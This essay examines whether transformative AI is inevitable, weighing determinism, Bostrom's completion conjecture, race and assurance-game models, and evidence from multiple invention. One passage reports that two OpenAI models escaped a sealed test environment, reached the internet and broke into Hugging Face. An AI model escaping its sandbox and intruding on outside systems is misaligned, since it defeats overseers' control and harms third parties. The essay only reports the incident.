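# Is Transformative AI Inevitable, and What Would That Mean for Control?

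## What it means to call a technology inevitable

To call a technology inevitable is to say that once people can build it, someone will, whatever others think. Scientists said this about the atomic bomb, and many people now say it about artificial intelligence (AI), claiming that someone will build transformative AI whatever people now decide. Executives of AI companies make this claim, and so do many of the people who most fear the result. If the claim were true, debates over whether to build such systems would be largely pointless, and the debates worth having would be about who controls them and how societies adapt.

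Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field. The first term describes an effect on the world and the second describes an ability, so AI could meet one definition without meeting the other. Cheap machines with only human-level skill might transform an economy, and a superintelligence that was never used outside the laboratory might have no effect on society. Much of the literature instead uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) loosely defines as AI that equals or beats people across a range of tasks.

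A technology is technically possible if the laws of nature allow it and people could build it given enough knowledge, skill, material and money. It need not be feasible today. *Do Machines Make History?* (Heilbroner, 1967) gives the example of steam. Hero of Alexandria made a small steam device in antiquity, but an engine that produced power economically had to wait until metalworkers could cast large iron cylinders with tolerable accuracy.

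### The argument in steps

People rarely set the argument out in full. Written down, it has two premises and two conclusions:

1. AI powerful enough to transform society is technically possible.
2. If a technology is possible, somebody eventually builds it.
3. So somebody will build transformative AI, whatever people now decide.
4. So people should welcome transformative AI and, if they can, hasten it.

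Even people who reject the claim that transformative AI is inevitable often accept that it is possible. *On Inevitability* (2026), an essay against the claim, accepts this because evolution designed the brain without being able to plan or easily backtrack, so engineers may well do better. Fisher and Severini, however, describe a varied group of sceptics who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. They also report that the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks superintelligence is likely to be feasible, but that no one can guarantee this in advance.

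The argument depends mostly on the premise that somebody builds whatever is possible, which is false as it stands because people could build many things that nobody will ever want. Defenders therefore narrow it. Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture, for example, covers only important basic capabilities and assumes that research does not effectively cease. The words "whatever people now decide" raise a further difficulty. A long record of people building what they could would support a prediction that they will continue, but not that they will do so regardless of anyone's decision, because the builders in the record were themselves deciding. To reach the stronger conclusion, the premise has to mean that decisions against building fail or that somebody else always undoes them, which is much harder to establish.

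Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give the fullest recent statement of the whole argument in *The future of AI is already written*. They hold that physical constraints and economic incentives have already largely fixed the course of civilization, and that AI which fully replaces human labour is therefore coming. They add that people should speed its arrival because the benefits will probably far outweigh the drawbacks. The three run Mechanize, which sells automation tools, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to work there.

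Their essay argues separately that full automation is inevitable and that it is desirable, a distinction many of its readers miss. The separation is right, since the fact that an event will happen doesn't show that it is good. *On Inevitability* uses death as an example. Everyone will die someday, but nobody takes this as a reason to die today. A person who believes transformative AI is certain can still dread it, and someone who thinks it would be wonderful but is far from certain has a better reason to work on it, since that work might decide whether it comes at all. Advice to hasten AI also makes sense only if human decisions can change when it arrives, so anyone who gives it concedes that something about the future of AI remains open.

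### What "inevitable" can cover

How much remains open depends on what the word means, and writers on AI use it for claims of very different strength.

Almost anything will happen over a long enough future, so the claim that superintelligence is inevitable is hard to refute and gives little information about the present. *On Inevitability* proposes writing "n-inevitable" instead, where n is a number of years. The forecast that AGI is 5-inevitable, for example, is wrong if AGI has not arrived within five years. Barnett and colleagues mostly defend the claim without a time limit, writing that bans and barriers "will only delay the inevitable". But a delay of fifty years would put the technology beyond the lifetimes of many of the people now arguing about it and give the rest a long time to prepare. Anyone who accepts that such a delay is achievable has accepted most of what advocates of restraint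 (a decision to delay, limit or forgo a technology that people could develop) usually ask for.

Obtaining a capability is also different from using it. Hero's steam device remained a curiosity for many centuries. Heilbroner gives a closer example, the system of interchangeable parts, which engineers introduced first in France and then independently in England. Neither country widely adopted it, for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and no guild traditions obstructed it. If AI follows this pattern, somebody may well build a system able to do the work of judges or generals while the law keeps it out of the courtroom and the army. Barnett and colleagues accept that regulating the use of a powerful technology may be possible even where forgoing it is not.

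Claims of inevitability also differ in what they take for granted. The sun will rise whatever anyone does. A factory will close if its costs stay above its revenues, but somebody could change the costs. Barnett and colleagues treat these two kinds of claim alike when they base their case on "hard physical constraints combined with unavoidable economic incentives". Nobody can change physical constraints, but incentives depend in part on taxes, subsidies, liability law and the conduct of rivals. Heilbroner, who was quite sympathetic to determinism, thought that the direction of technical advance responds to the rewards a society offers. A claim that holds only under present incentives is a forecast, and it fits what Fisher and Severini call the "weak" view, that an AI transformation is probable, rather than the "strong" view, that it is certain. Defenders of inevitability can reply that a government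 can change its own laws but cannot so easily remove the gain a rival state would make by going ahead alone, and that an incentive nobody can change works much like a physical constraint. Whether the incentives to build AI are of this kind is perhaps the central factual dispute.

Finally, a technology may be bound to arrive even if its form and who controls it are not fixed. On form, Barnett and colleagues expect autonomous agents that replace workers, and regard the hope for tools that merely assist workers as mistaken in the long run. Heilbroner was cautious about control. He thought that the computer would certainly bring the technician and the bureaucrat, but that nobody could say whether it would bring "the latter-day capitalist or the commissar". The same applies to AI. Even if some country would eventually have built it, it does not follow that particular companies must build it, that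 particular laws must govern them, or that particular people must own the result.

These meanings matter because people often use evidence for a modest claim to support a bold one. A historian might show that, given the incentives of the time, someone would eventually have acquired a capability. It would be a serious error to conclude from this that the present laboratories will deploy superintelligence within ten years and that no law can prevent it.

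### Where the idea comes from

As early as November 1945, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, stated both conclusions of the argument in a speech to its scientists at Los Alamos. According to the Nuclear Museum's text, he told them that they had done the job because it was "an organic necessity", and that a scientist "cannot stop such a thing". He immediately added that it is good to find out how the world works and to give mankind the greatest possible power over it.

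The bluntest version of the idea, that what can be made will be made, is usually attributed to Dennis Gabor, the physicist who won a Nobel Prize for inventing holography. On its own it sounds fatalistic, which fits badly with the rest of what Gabor wrote. *You can't predict the future by inventing it* recalls that in 1963 he said nobody can predict the future, but "futures can be invented". In a passage from his 1970 book *Innovations*, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Dennis Gabor Quotes*, he said the most urgent task of current technology was to repair the damage done by the technology of yesterday. Read with these remarks, the maxim looks more like a complaint about people's habit of making whatever they can than a law of history.

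Hasan Ozbekhan, a theorist of planning, saw a moral confusion in the same habit. Philosophers have long held that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The subtitle of Ozbekhan's chapter *The Triumph of Technology*, "'Can' Implies 'Ought'", reverses this rule, so that merely being able to do something becomes a reason to do it. His remedy was normative planning, in which a society first settles its norms and then judges feasibility in light of them. Others used nearly the same formula with approval. *If it can be done, it must be done*, from McLuhan's New Sciences, quotes the historian Charles Gillispie, who wrote in 1977 of the conviction that "if something can be done it should be done" and traced it to Galileo and his predecessors.

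Heilbroner's article gave the idea its most careful early treatment, and Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits the article with renewing the debate among historians of technology. The debate concerns technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely fixes the shape of society. Heilbroner addressed those two claims separately.

He argued that technology develops in one main sequence, in which the steam-mill could come only after the hand-mill. He offered three pieces of evidence: inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, technology advances in small steps with few leaps, and informed people can predict its broad direction. He attributed the sequence to an age's stock of knowledge and its industrial skill, which limit what it can build. He called the evidence suggestive but well short of proof, and he confined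 the sequence to societies that are interested in developing productive technology.

Heilbroner thought that machinery largely determines what kind of workers an economy needs and how managers must organize them, but leaves much of politics open. He called this "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher William James. A hard determinist about technology holds that it follows its own course and carries society along with it. A soft determinist holds that technology strongly influences society but is also shaped by society's wages, laws, markets and wars. Heilbroner therefore described technology as a "mediating factor" rather than the prime mover. He also treated determinism itself as the product of a particular period, when markets and science had freed technical change but the agencies that might guide it were still rudimentary. On this view, technology may look unstoppable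 because nobody has yet built the means of stopping it. He expected the problem to persist until there was far more public control than existed in 1967.

The inevitability claim depends only on the thesis about development. A person can believe that AI is certain to arrive and still think that societies can arrange themselves around it in many ways.

According to Fisher and Severini, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge was the first to publish the claim about machines in particular, in 1983. Vinge held that a "singularity", a point past which accelerating technology changes human affairs beyond recognition, was certain, and that the technical route to it was unpredictable and unimportant. In 1993 he added that so much would be at stake that people would stop at nothing to be first. This brought the argument close to its present form, in which competition has replaced an inner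 logic of technology as the reason given for inevitability.

In 2019 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the *New York Times* that "Technology happens because it is possible". Garrison Lovely, who argues in Obsolete that human-level AI is not inevitable, notes that Altman was consciously paraphrasing Oppenheimer. The closest original, given by Today in Science History, is a remark that the deep things in science are found "because it was possible to find them". Oppenheimer was speaking of discoveries, and Altman's version extends the thought to technology. That extension is questionable because a technology, unlike a fact about nature, needs somebody to pay for it, build it and keep it running. Lovely similarly responds that technology comes from deliberate human choices, and that people can alter the forces behind those choices.

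Most scholars of technology would side with Lovely. In *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary observes that specialists now favour theories in which society shapes technology, while politicians and engineers still talk about AI as a force that acts on society from outside. He quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who complained some twenty-five years earlier that his colleagues seemed not to notice this gap, and that their theories explained past choices better than they helped with present ones.

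### Why the question is now a practical one

For most of this history, superintelligence was a subject for novelists and a few philosophers. The strongest AI models of December 2026 work as agents, carrying out long tasks alone or in large teams. They often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, they have settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and they write most of the code at the leading laboratories. In July 2026 Altman said that the world was already "in the singularity", a description Riemer and Peter (2026) reject in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that he also said he was thinking about what comes after superintelligent AI, for the first time in more than a decade. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment during an internal cybersecurity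 evaluation, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not set out to attack Hugging Face. The owners of Hero's steam device could leave it unused for as long as they liked, but it is harder to leave a capability unused when the technology can act without further instruction.

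## Arguments from theory: the completion conjecture and models of competition

The premise that somebody eventually builds whatever is possible needs support, and theorists have offered two different arguments for it. Bostrom argues that if research continues long enough, people will reach every capability worth having. The other argument is that restraint cannot last among rivals, because anyone who forgoes a powerful technology will lose out to somebody who does not.

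### The Technological Completion Conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He presents this as a bolder version of the expectation that people will obtain most such capabilities in the long run if development continues on a broad front. He does not insist on the bolder version, and allows that a reader may find the idea plausible and still look for exceptions.

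The conjecture's condition is that research as a whole continues. Human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization would end research, so someone who expects either can accept the conjecture and still doubt that anybody will build superintelligence. But the condition still holds if only one kind of research is banned. If the law forbids training large AI models while physicists and chip designers carry on, the conjecture implies that the ban will eventually fail.

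"Important basic capabilities" is a narrower phrase than "technologies". A capability is something people can do, and several technologies may provide it. Crossing the Atlantic in a day is a capability. Concorde was one product that provided it, and the conjecture doesn't imply that anyone had to build Concorde. Bostrom gives no test of what counts as important or basic, so hard cases are open to argument. Popular versions often drop the phrase. The EA Forum's short reference entry, *Technological completion conjecture*, applies the conjecture to "all technological capabilities allowed by the laws of physics". That wording is much less plausible because it again includes things that nobody will ever want.

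The conjecture also has no date, so it would be true whether people obtained superintelligence in 2030 or in the year 30,000.

In a footnote, Bostrom illustrates the idea by comparing research to sand poured into a large box of finite volume, which represents all the basic capabilities that technology could provide. How one pours determines where the piles rise first and how fast, but anyone who keeps pouring will fill the whole box. He reasons that progress in one field makes progress in others easier. A capability that nobody funds may arrive by an indirect route, or better instruments and understanding may make it possible to develop directly with very little effort.

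This argument is stronger about neglect than about opposition. Sand runs into an empty corner by itself, but the analogy leaves out people who wall the corner off and maintain the wall. Defenders of the conjecture can answer that enforcement would have to keep expanding. If general progress makes a forbidden capability cheaper every year, the authorities must stop ever smaller projects, and eventually a few people with ordinary equipment. Whether they could do this depends on how fast their own methods improve. Bostrom uses "technology" broadly enough to include institutions and procedures, such as double-entry bookkeeping. His conjecture therefore implies that people will also develop better ways to enforce agreements, but not that they will do so in time.

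Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that even endless effort would never achieve it. Or people might be able to develop a capability but never do so, even though research in general continued. Permanent restraint would be an example of the second. The conjecture is therefore not evidence that a permanent ban on superintelligence would fail, because it already assumes that no such ban succeeds.

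He also notes that people may obtain a capability and never use it. The results depend on laws, customs, individual choices, chance and the order in which technologies arrive. Because the order matters, some people favour differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding protective ones.

The conjecture supports a weaker claim about AI than defenders of inevitability usually want. The ability to do most human intellectual work by machine is surely important and basic. If it is possible, and research continues, the conjecture implies that somebody will eventually have it, though perhaps not in this century or by anything like present methods. Bostrom argues that short-term choices about research do not affect which capabilities people eventually attain, but his argument does not cover a choice that people keep making for centuries.

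### Whether general machine intelligence is possible

The conjecture covers only possible technologies, so an opponent can accept it and still deny that the relevant kind of AI is possible. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate the thesis of their earlier book, that AGI is mathematically impossible.

They argue that a computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if somebody can obtain an adequate model of that system, because computers execute algorithms and algorithms implement mathematical models. Human intelligence, they say, comes from a complex system, meaning one that evolves, stays out of equilibrium, changes its behaviour with context and has no fixed space of possible states. In their view, mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, and faster hardware would not make up for the lack of an adequate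 model.

The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if the average over one long history equals the average over many parallel histories. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, but a single player who keeps playing loses about 5% a round, because one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. They argue that machine learning depends on regularity that life lacks. Training fits a model to past examples, and the guarantee that it will perform well on new ones holds only if they come from the same distribution. In their view, human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the guarantee always fails there.

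The main reply comes from physics. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer (a quantum one, in his version) could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. His proposal strengthens an older thesis of Alonzo Church and Alan Turing about what a mechanical procedure can compute. A brain is a finite physical system, so a computer could in principle simulate one and do whatever a brain does.

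Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, answer that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, not a theorem, and that a simulation would need the equations and exact initial state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody could obtain. They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one history of one brain and would not predict the open world in which the brain has to act.

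These answers succeed against any plan to build AI by copying a brain particle by particle. The reply from physics then shows only that no known law forbids machine intelligence. In Bostrom's terms, Landgrebe and Smith describe a capability that physics permits but no amount of effort could achieve.

Their case for this seems to fail at another point. They assume that a machine must contain an adequate model of a complex system before it can act intelligently in that system. Yet brains learn from a limited past and then cope with situations they have never met. Landgrebe and Smith agree, and even call this ability intelligence. If brains manage without a complete mathematical model of the world, then something less is enough, and engineers might find it too, perhaps by blind search, as evolution did. Landgrebe and Smith would say that a computer, unlike a brain, has only models to work with.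 But partial models can be good or bad, and we would need experiments to find out how good they can become.

Landgrebe and Smith are sceptical of the experimental evidence, with some reason. Their best example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models scored near 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. It found material flaws in 59.4% of them, and found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith fairly concede that a bad test does not show that models lack an ability.

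Other evidence does not have this defect. When AI models solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades, the solutions cannot have been in their training data. This counts heavily against Landgrebe and Smith's expectation that models will be unable to cope with material absent from their training. It is weaker evidence against their thesis about open-ended environments, since mathematics has fixed rules. The case of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with that thesis, because the open internet is nothing like a fixed test.

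Even if they were right about AGI, transformative AI could still arrive. They accept that language models are very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully. Steam engines helped transform society without any intelligence, so machines that never match the full range of human intelligence might do so too.

### Competition as a selecting force

If such AI is possible, an argument that it is inevitable must still explain why people could not decline to build it. The historian Alex Roland compares technology to an open door. People open the door by inventing something, then decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička (2026) follows Roland on this point in *Why do we need social singularity?*. Allan Dafoe, who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has a retort, which he repeated in an interview with 80,000 Hours in February 2025. He agreed that technology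 merely opens the door, but said "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

Dafoe's mechanism works by selection. Communities can adopt or refuse a technology for any reason, but they compete for the resources they need to survive. If one community adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, the others must eventually copy it or lose resources to it. This can happen without anyone intending it, and without constant war, because leaders anticipate what would happen if they fell behind. Dafoe compares this anticipation to a wind tunnel, which lets engineers reject a bad wing without crashing an aeroplane.

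His clearest case is Japan, whose Tokugawa rulers, as he tells it, suppressed firearms and limited contact with the outside world for about two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships and cannon, and within a generation the Japanese were rapidly importing Western industry. Milner and Solstad provide supporting statistical evidence in *Technological Change and the International System*. They find that states adopt new technology faster when power is spread more evenly among them and competition is therefore stronger, which they attribute to leaders' fear of attack or coercion.

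This is the best general reason to think that restraint fails, but its scope is limited. Milner and Solstad studied adoption, mostly of technology invented abroad, and selection likewise explains how a technology spreads once somebody has it, but not why anyone must build it first. If only a few states or companies could build a superintelligence and all of them held back, nobody would be under pressure to copy it. Dafoe thinks that military competition is much weaker than it used to be. In the academic version of his theory, he also placed environmental selection above military and economic selection, since a society can beat its neighbours and still ruin the conditions it depends on. An AI system that its owners could not control might likewise ruin the conditions they depend on. Selection favours technologies that help their adopters, and people disagree about whether superintelligence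 would.

### A formal race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds and 0 after a disaster. Here e measures enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind whose AI succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster).

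Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

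The risk of disaster depends heavily on the number of teams, their enmity and what they know about capabilities. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, both teams take every precaution and the risk is zero. With five teams it is 60%, but it returns to zero if e falls to 0.4. Information also raises the risk. For the two hostile teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 33% when each team knows its own capability and about 42% when each knows everyone's. A leader has more reason to cut its precautions when it can see a rival close behind.

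This model assumes that somebody builds the AI, since every team has entered the race before the model begins and no team can leave. It helps to explain why the builders might be careless, but it gives no reason to think that somebody must build the AI or that restraint is hopeless.

### The unilateralist's curse

Restraint can fail even without rivalry. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine N agents who care only about the common good. Any one of them can take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. The step has a true value V*, which nobody knows. Each agent estimates V* with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is positive.

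Suppose that V* is negative, so that nobody should act. If each of N agents has a chance p of wrongly estimating it as positive, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With V* = −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. The most optimistic agent's estimate determines whether anybody acts, so the chance that somebody does rises from about 16% with one agent to about 50% with four and about 82% with ten.

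The hydrogen bomb is a real example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all of them kept it secret. Then the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it, because they believed nuclear secrecy was bad for public debate.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can pool their evidence, defer to others, or require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. In one version of the model, the best threshold for that estimate rises from zero for a single agent to 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four.

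The curse applies to AI if many developers can each release a dangerous system and disagree about whether it is dangerous. Two of the model's assumptions fit AI rather badly. Developers' errors are not independent, because they read the same research and watch the same accidents, so ten companies may hold only three or four separate opinions. Developers also can't act entirely alone, because training frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) takes chips, electricity and capital from others, who could refuse. But commercial motives, which the model leaves out, make release more likely. The curse can also work against restraint. If an agreement needs everyone's consent, as a treaty on superintelligence might, a single party that underrates it can block it.

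### Two games that look alike

Whether rival states could both hold back depends a good deal on which game they are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races.

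The table gives illustrative payoffs to one state. In the assurance game, the figures for mutual restraint, racing alone and holding back alone come from *Against racing to AGI* (2025). The other figures are chosen to fit the definitions.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival holds back | 7 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 5 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
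| It holds back and the rival races | 0 | 0 |

The two games differ only in the top row. A state that races while its rival holds back gets 7 in the prisoner's dilemma and 3 in the assurance game, compared with 5 in either game if it holds back too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats a race to superintelligence as an assurance game because the dangers are so great that a state would be better off holding back if it were sure its rival would.

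That does not guarantee restraint, because an assurance game has two stable outcomes and one of them is mutual racing. With the payoffs in the table, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. A race may follow if even one government wrongly believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma, or suspects that the other believes this.

The beliefs that matter most are therefore about the value of winning and the danger of racing. People who think the winner will probably keep control of its AI and gain a decisive advantage (one so large that those without the technology cannot compete) will put a high value on racing alone, which makes AI a prisoner's dilemma for them. It will look like an assurance game to anyone who thinks the winner will probably lose control or provoke a war. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026)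 add two more beliefs, about how far ahead the leader is and how certain anyone can be that superintelligence is achievable. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and allow the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of winning.

Their model produces four situations. If both states fear losing control enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they fear it much less than a rival's victory, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. The assurance game lies between these two cases. In the fourth situation, the leader pauses but the laggard does not, because it sees a small chance to overtake. Pausing is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller, and when there is moderate doubt about whether superintelligence can be built. Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a moratorium seems limited now, but they think it is growing as governments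 and the public take the danger more seriously. If they are right that moderate doubt makes pausing easier, then confident predictions of superintelligence make a race more likely.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes the opposing case that, under its assumptions, the only equilibrium is for everyone to accelerate, even though everyone would be better off if they coordinated to hold back. No world authority can enforce an agreement, developers can copy model weights and hide training runs, and nobody may know which capabilities are dangerous until they exist. The paper also suggests that leaders may see falling behind as certain and immediate, and catastrophe as only possible and distant. These obstacles are serious, but most of them concern trust and verification, and would prevent cooperation in an assurance game too. They do not show that a state would still want to race if it were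 sure its rival would hold back.

In the models so far, each side chooses once. Real developers watch one another and adjust, as do the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of full speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a hazard rate of disaster, which is the chance per unit of time that disaster strikes, given that it hasn't yet. Disaster ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

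If the hazard is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and they pace themselves to keep level with safety research. At intermediate hazards both patterns are stable, as in an assurance game. Suppose that profits grow by 20% a year faster when both firms race than when both stand still, and that safety advances at half of full speed. Pacing then lowers profit growth by 10 percentage points a year, so two firms that are level with each other do better by pacing together only if racing carries an effective hazard above 10% a year. This threshold is very high because the firms ignore the harm to everyone else. Governments that counted the whole loss would stop racing at a much lower hazard.

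Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues reach the seemingly opposite result, that information raises the danger, because the teams in their model choose only once and can use information only to decide how much risk to run. Firms that keep choosing can use it to respond when a rival speeds up. Repeated choice is closer to real AI development, so the case for openness is probably the stronger one. But even perfect pacing only causes a delay, because capability still rises at the speed of safety research, and if that research never stops, the firms eventually pass any given level of capability.

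### What "eventually" depends on

Suppose, as an illustration, that n developers work independently and each has a chance p of building some technology in any year. The chance that at least one builds it within T years is 1 − (1 − p)^(nT), which has the same form as the formula for the unilateralist's curse. With p = 2% and T = 10, the chance is about 98% for 20 developers and 45% for three. Over a decade, the inevitability claim therefore depends heavily on how many developers could really build transformative AI.

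Suppose that enforcement cuts p to 0.2% for each of the three developers. The chance that somebody succeeds within ten years falls to about 6%, but over a thousand years it is still more than 99%. The conjecture relies on the same reasoning, that any constant chance, however small, becomes a near certainty over a long enough period.

But the chance doesn't have to stay constant. The next table keeps the 6% chance for the first decade and varies the hazard rate after that.

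| Hazard rate after the first decade | Within 50 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every decade | 84% | almost 100% | certain |
| Stays constant | 26% | over 99% | certain |
| Falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its first level | 13% | 27% | certain |
| Halves every decade | 11% | 11% | 11% |

If the hazard halves every decade, the chance that anyone ever builds the technology stays near 11%, even though research never stops and the hazard never reaches zero. An event is certain in the long run only if its hazards, added up over all future time, have no finite total, and halving gives a finite one. The slower decline in the third row gives an infinite total, so the technology is inevitable, but this has no practical importance because the chance that it has been built takes more than half a million years to reach 50%.

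In these terms, the Technological Completion Conjecture is that the total hazard for every important basic capability grows without limit as long as research continues. Bostrom supports it with reasons to expect the hazard to rise, or at least not to fall quickly. Dafoe gave a similar reason in the 80,000 Hours interview. Some of the central ideas behind neural networks came long before they were useful, because computing was too expensive. Once it was cheap enough for any doctoral student to experiment, he thought, somebody was very likely to make the breakthroughs. If the cost of building a dangerous AI system falls in the same way, more people will be able to build one each year, and even a ban that holds at first will become harder to enforce over the decades.

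The hazard could instead fall if inspectors got better at detecting large training runs, governments came to trust one another after years of compliance, or early accidents convinced most developers that the technology would hurt its owners. The developers would also no longer be independent if they all obeyed the same agreement, and its collapse could free all of them at once.

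## Evidence from the history of invention

Historians can help establish how high the hazard rate has been for technologies whose preconditions were in place. Heilbroner's first piece of evidence that technology follows a single sequence was that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. Sociologists call this multiple discovery when the inventors work independently. If most inventions have several potential inventors, removing any one inventor changes little.

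### Lists of multiples

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) recounts that they compiled it from histories of the sciences and of mechanical invention. For example, four people observed sunspots in 1611, and Newton and Leibniz each devised the calculus. Ogburn did not think every invention was inevitable. He thought the steamboat was very likely once people had boats and steam engines, but he was less sure about the wheel, which he believed people had invented only once.

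In 1961, Robert Merton went further and proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes one of his examples, Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. A discovery made only once is weak evidence against Merton, because people have little reason to repeat an invention they already know about. But this also makes his hypothesis hard to refute. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes him calling it "apparently incorrigible".

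Historians have also questioned whether the discoveries grouped together in such lists were the same. Thomas Kuhn argued that the scientists credited with discovering the conservation of energy in the 1840s had found different pieces of what later became one principle.

A more basic problem is that a list of multiples leaves out the inventions that only one person or group came up with. Clancy notes in *How common is independent discovery?* that such a list shows only that several people can have the same idea, not how often they do. The table gives some estimates of how often this happens. The first four come from studies Clancy reviews, and the last two from Potter (2025), *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*.

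| Sample | What counts as a multiple | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,947 academics surveyed in 1966 | Somebody else publishes a project first | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Separate teams work out closely related proteins | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Two or more papers introduce a term in the same year | 5.6% |
| US patent applications, about 1996–2012 | Two applicants dispute who invented first | 0.02% |
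| About 190 major inventions, 1800–1970 | Several people describe, attempt or achieve it | 55% |
| The same inventions | Several people succeed or nearly succeed | 38% |

Potter took the inventions from a Wikipedia timeline and searched the history of each for rival efforts. He counted an earlier description only if its mechanism could plausibly have worked. He tried to exclude copying, as when Thomas Hancock developed vulcanized rubber after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's, but generally trusted the literature when it described two efforts as independent. The rate of multiples varied little by decade or by type of invention.

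*The Myth of the Sole Inventor* claims that separate teams invent "almost all" significant new technologies at nearly the same time. Potter's figures are well below that, though far above the rates for ordinary papers and patents. The patent figure is probably too low because, as INSEAD Knowledge points out, rival teams can share credit in science but not in the patent system. But importance probably explains most of the gap. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy calculates that if someone else has a 2–3% chance of discovering an idea each year, the chance that nobody does in twenty years is 54–67%. At 10% a year, which he thinks plausible for an important idea, it is 12%. He concludes that important discoveries are robust to the loss of their discoverer, but minor ones are not. Transformative AI is surely an important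 one, and unlike some discoveries, it looked important long before anyone could build it.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested Merton's idea on a much larger scale, using a database of 40 million journal articles. They measured how far each paper displaced the earlier work it cited, with the index D = (a − b)/(a + b + c), where a is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. They selected 12,564 highly cited papers with a high D and treated those that displaced the same earlier paper as multiples. By this measure, breakthroughs usually come in groups, and they take this as support for Merton.

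This is weaker evidence than the size of the database suggests, because two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery. The measure also doesn't establish independence. One of their examples is the double helix of DNA, which they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed independently of James Watson and Francis Crick. But Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray results before they finished their model. Another study, *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), shows how much the count depends on the definition. It classes 64 of 80 papers from a set of Nobel Prize-winning work as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of these the same authors reported a finding in several papers, which leaves only 34 that are independent.

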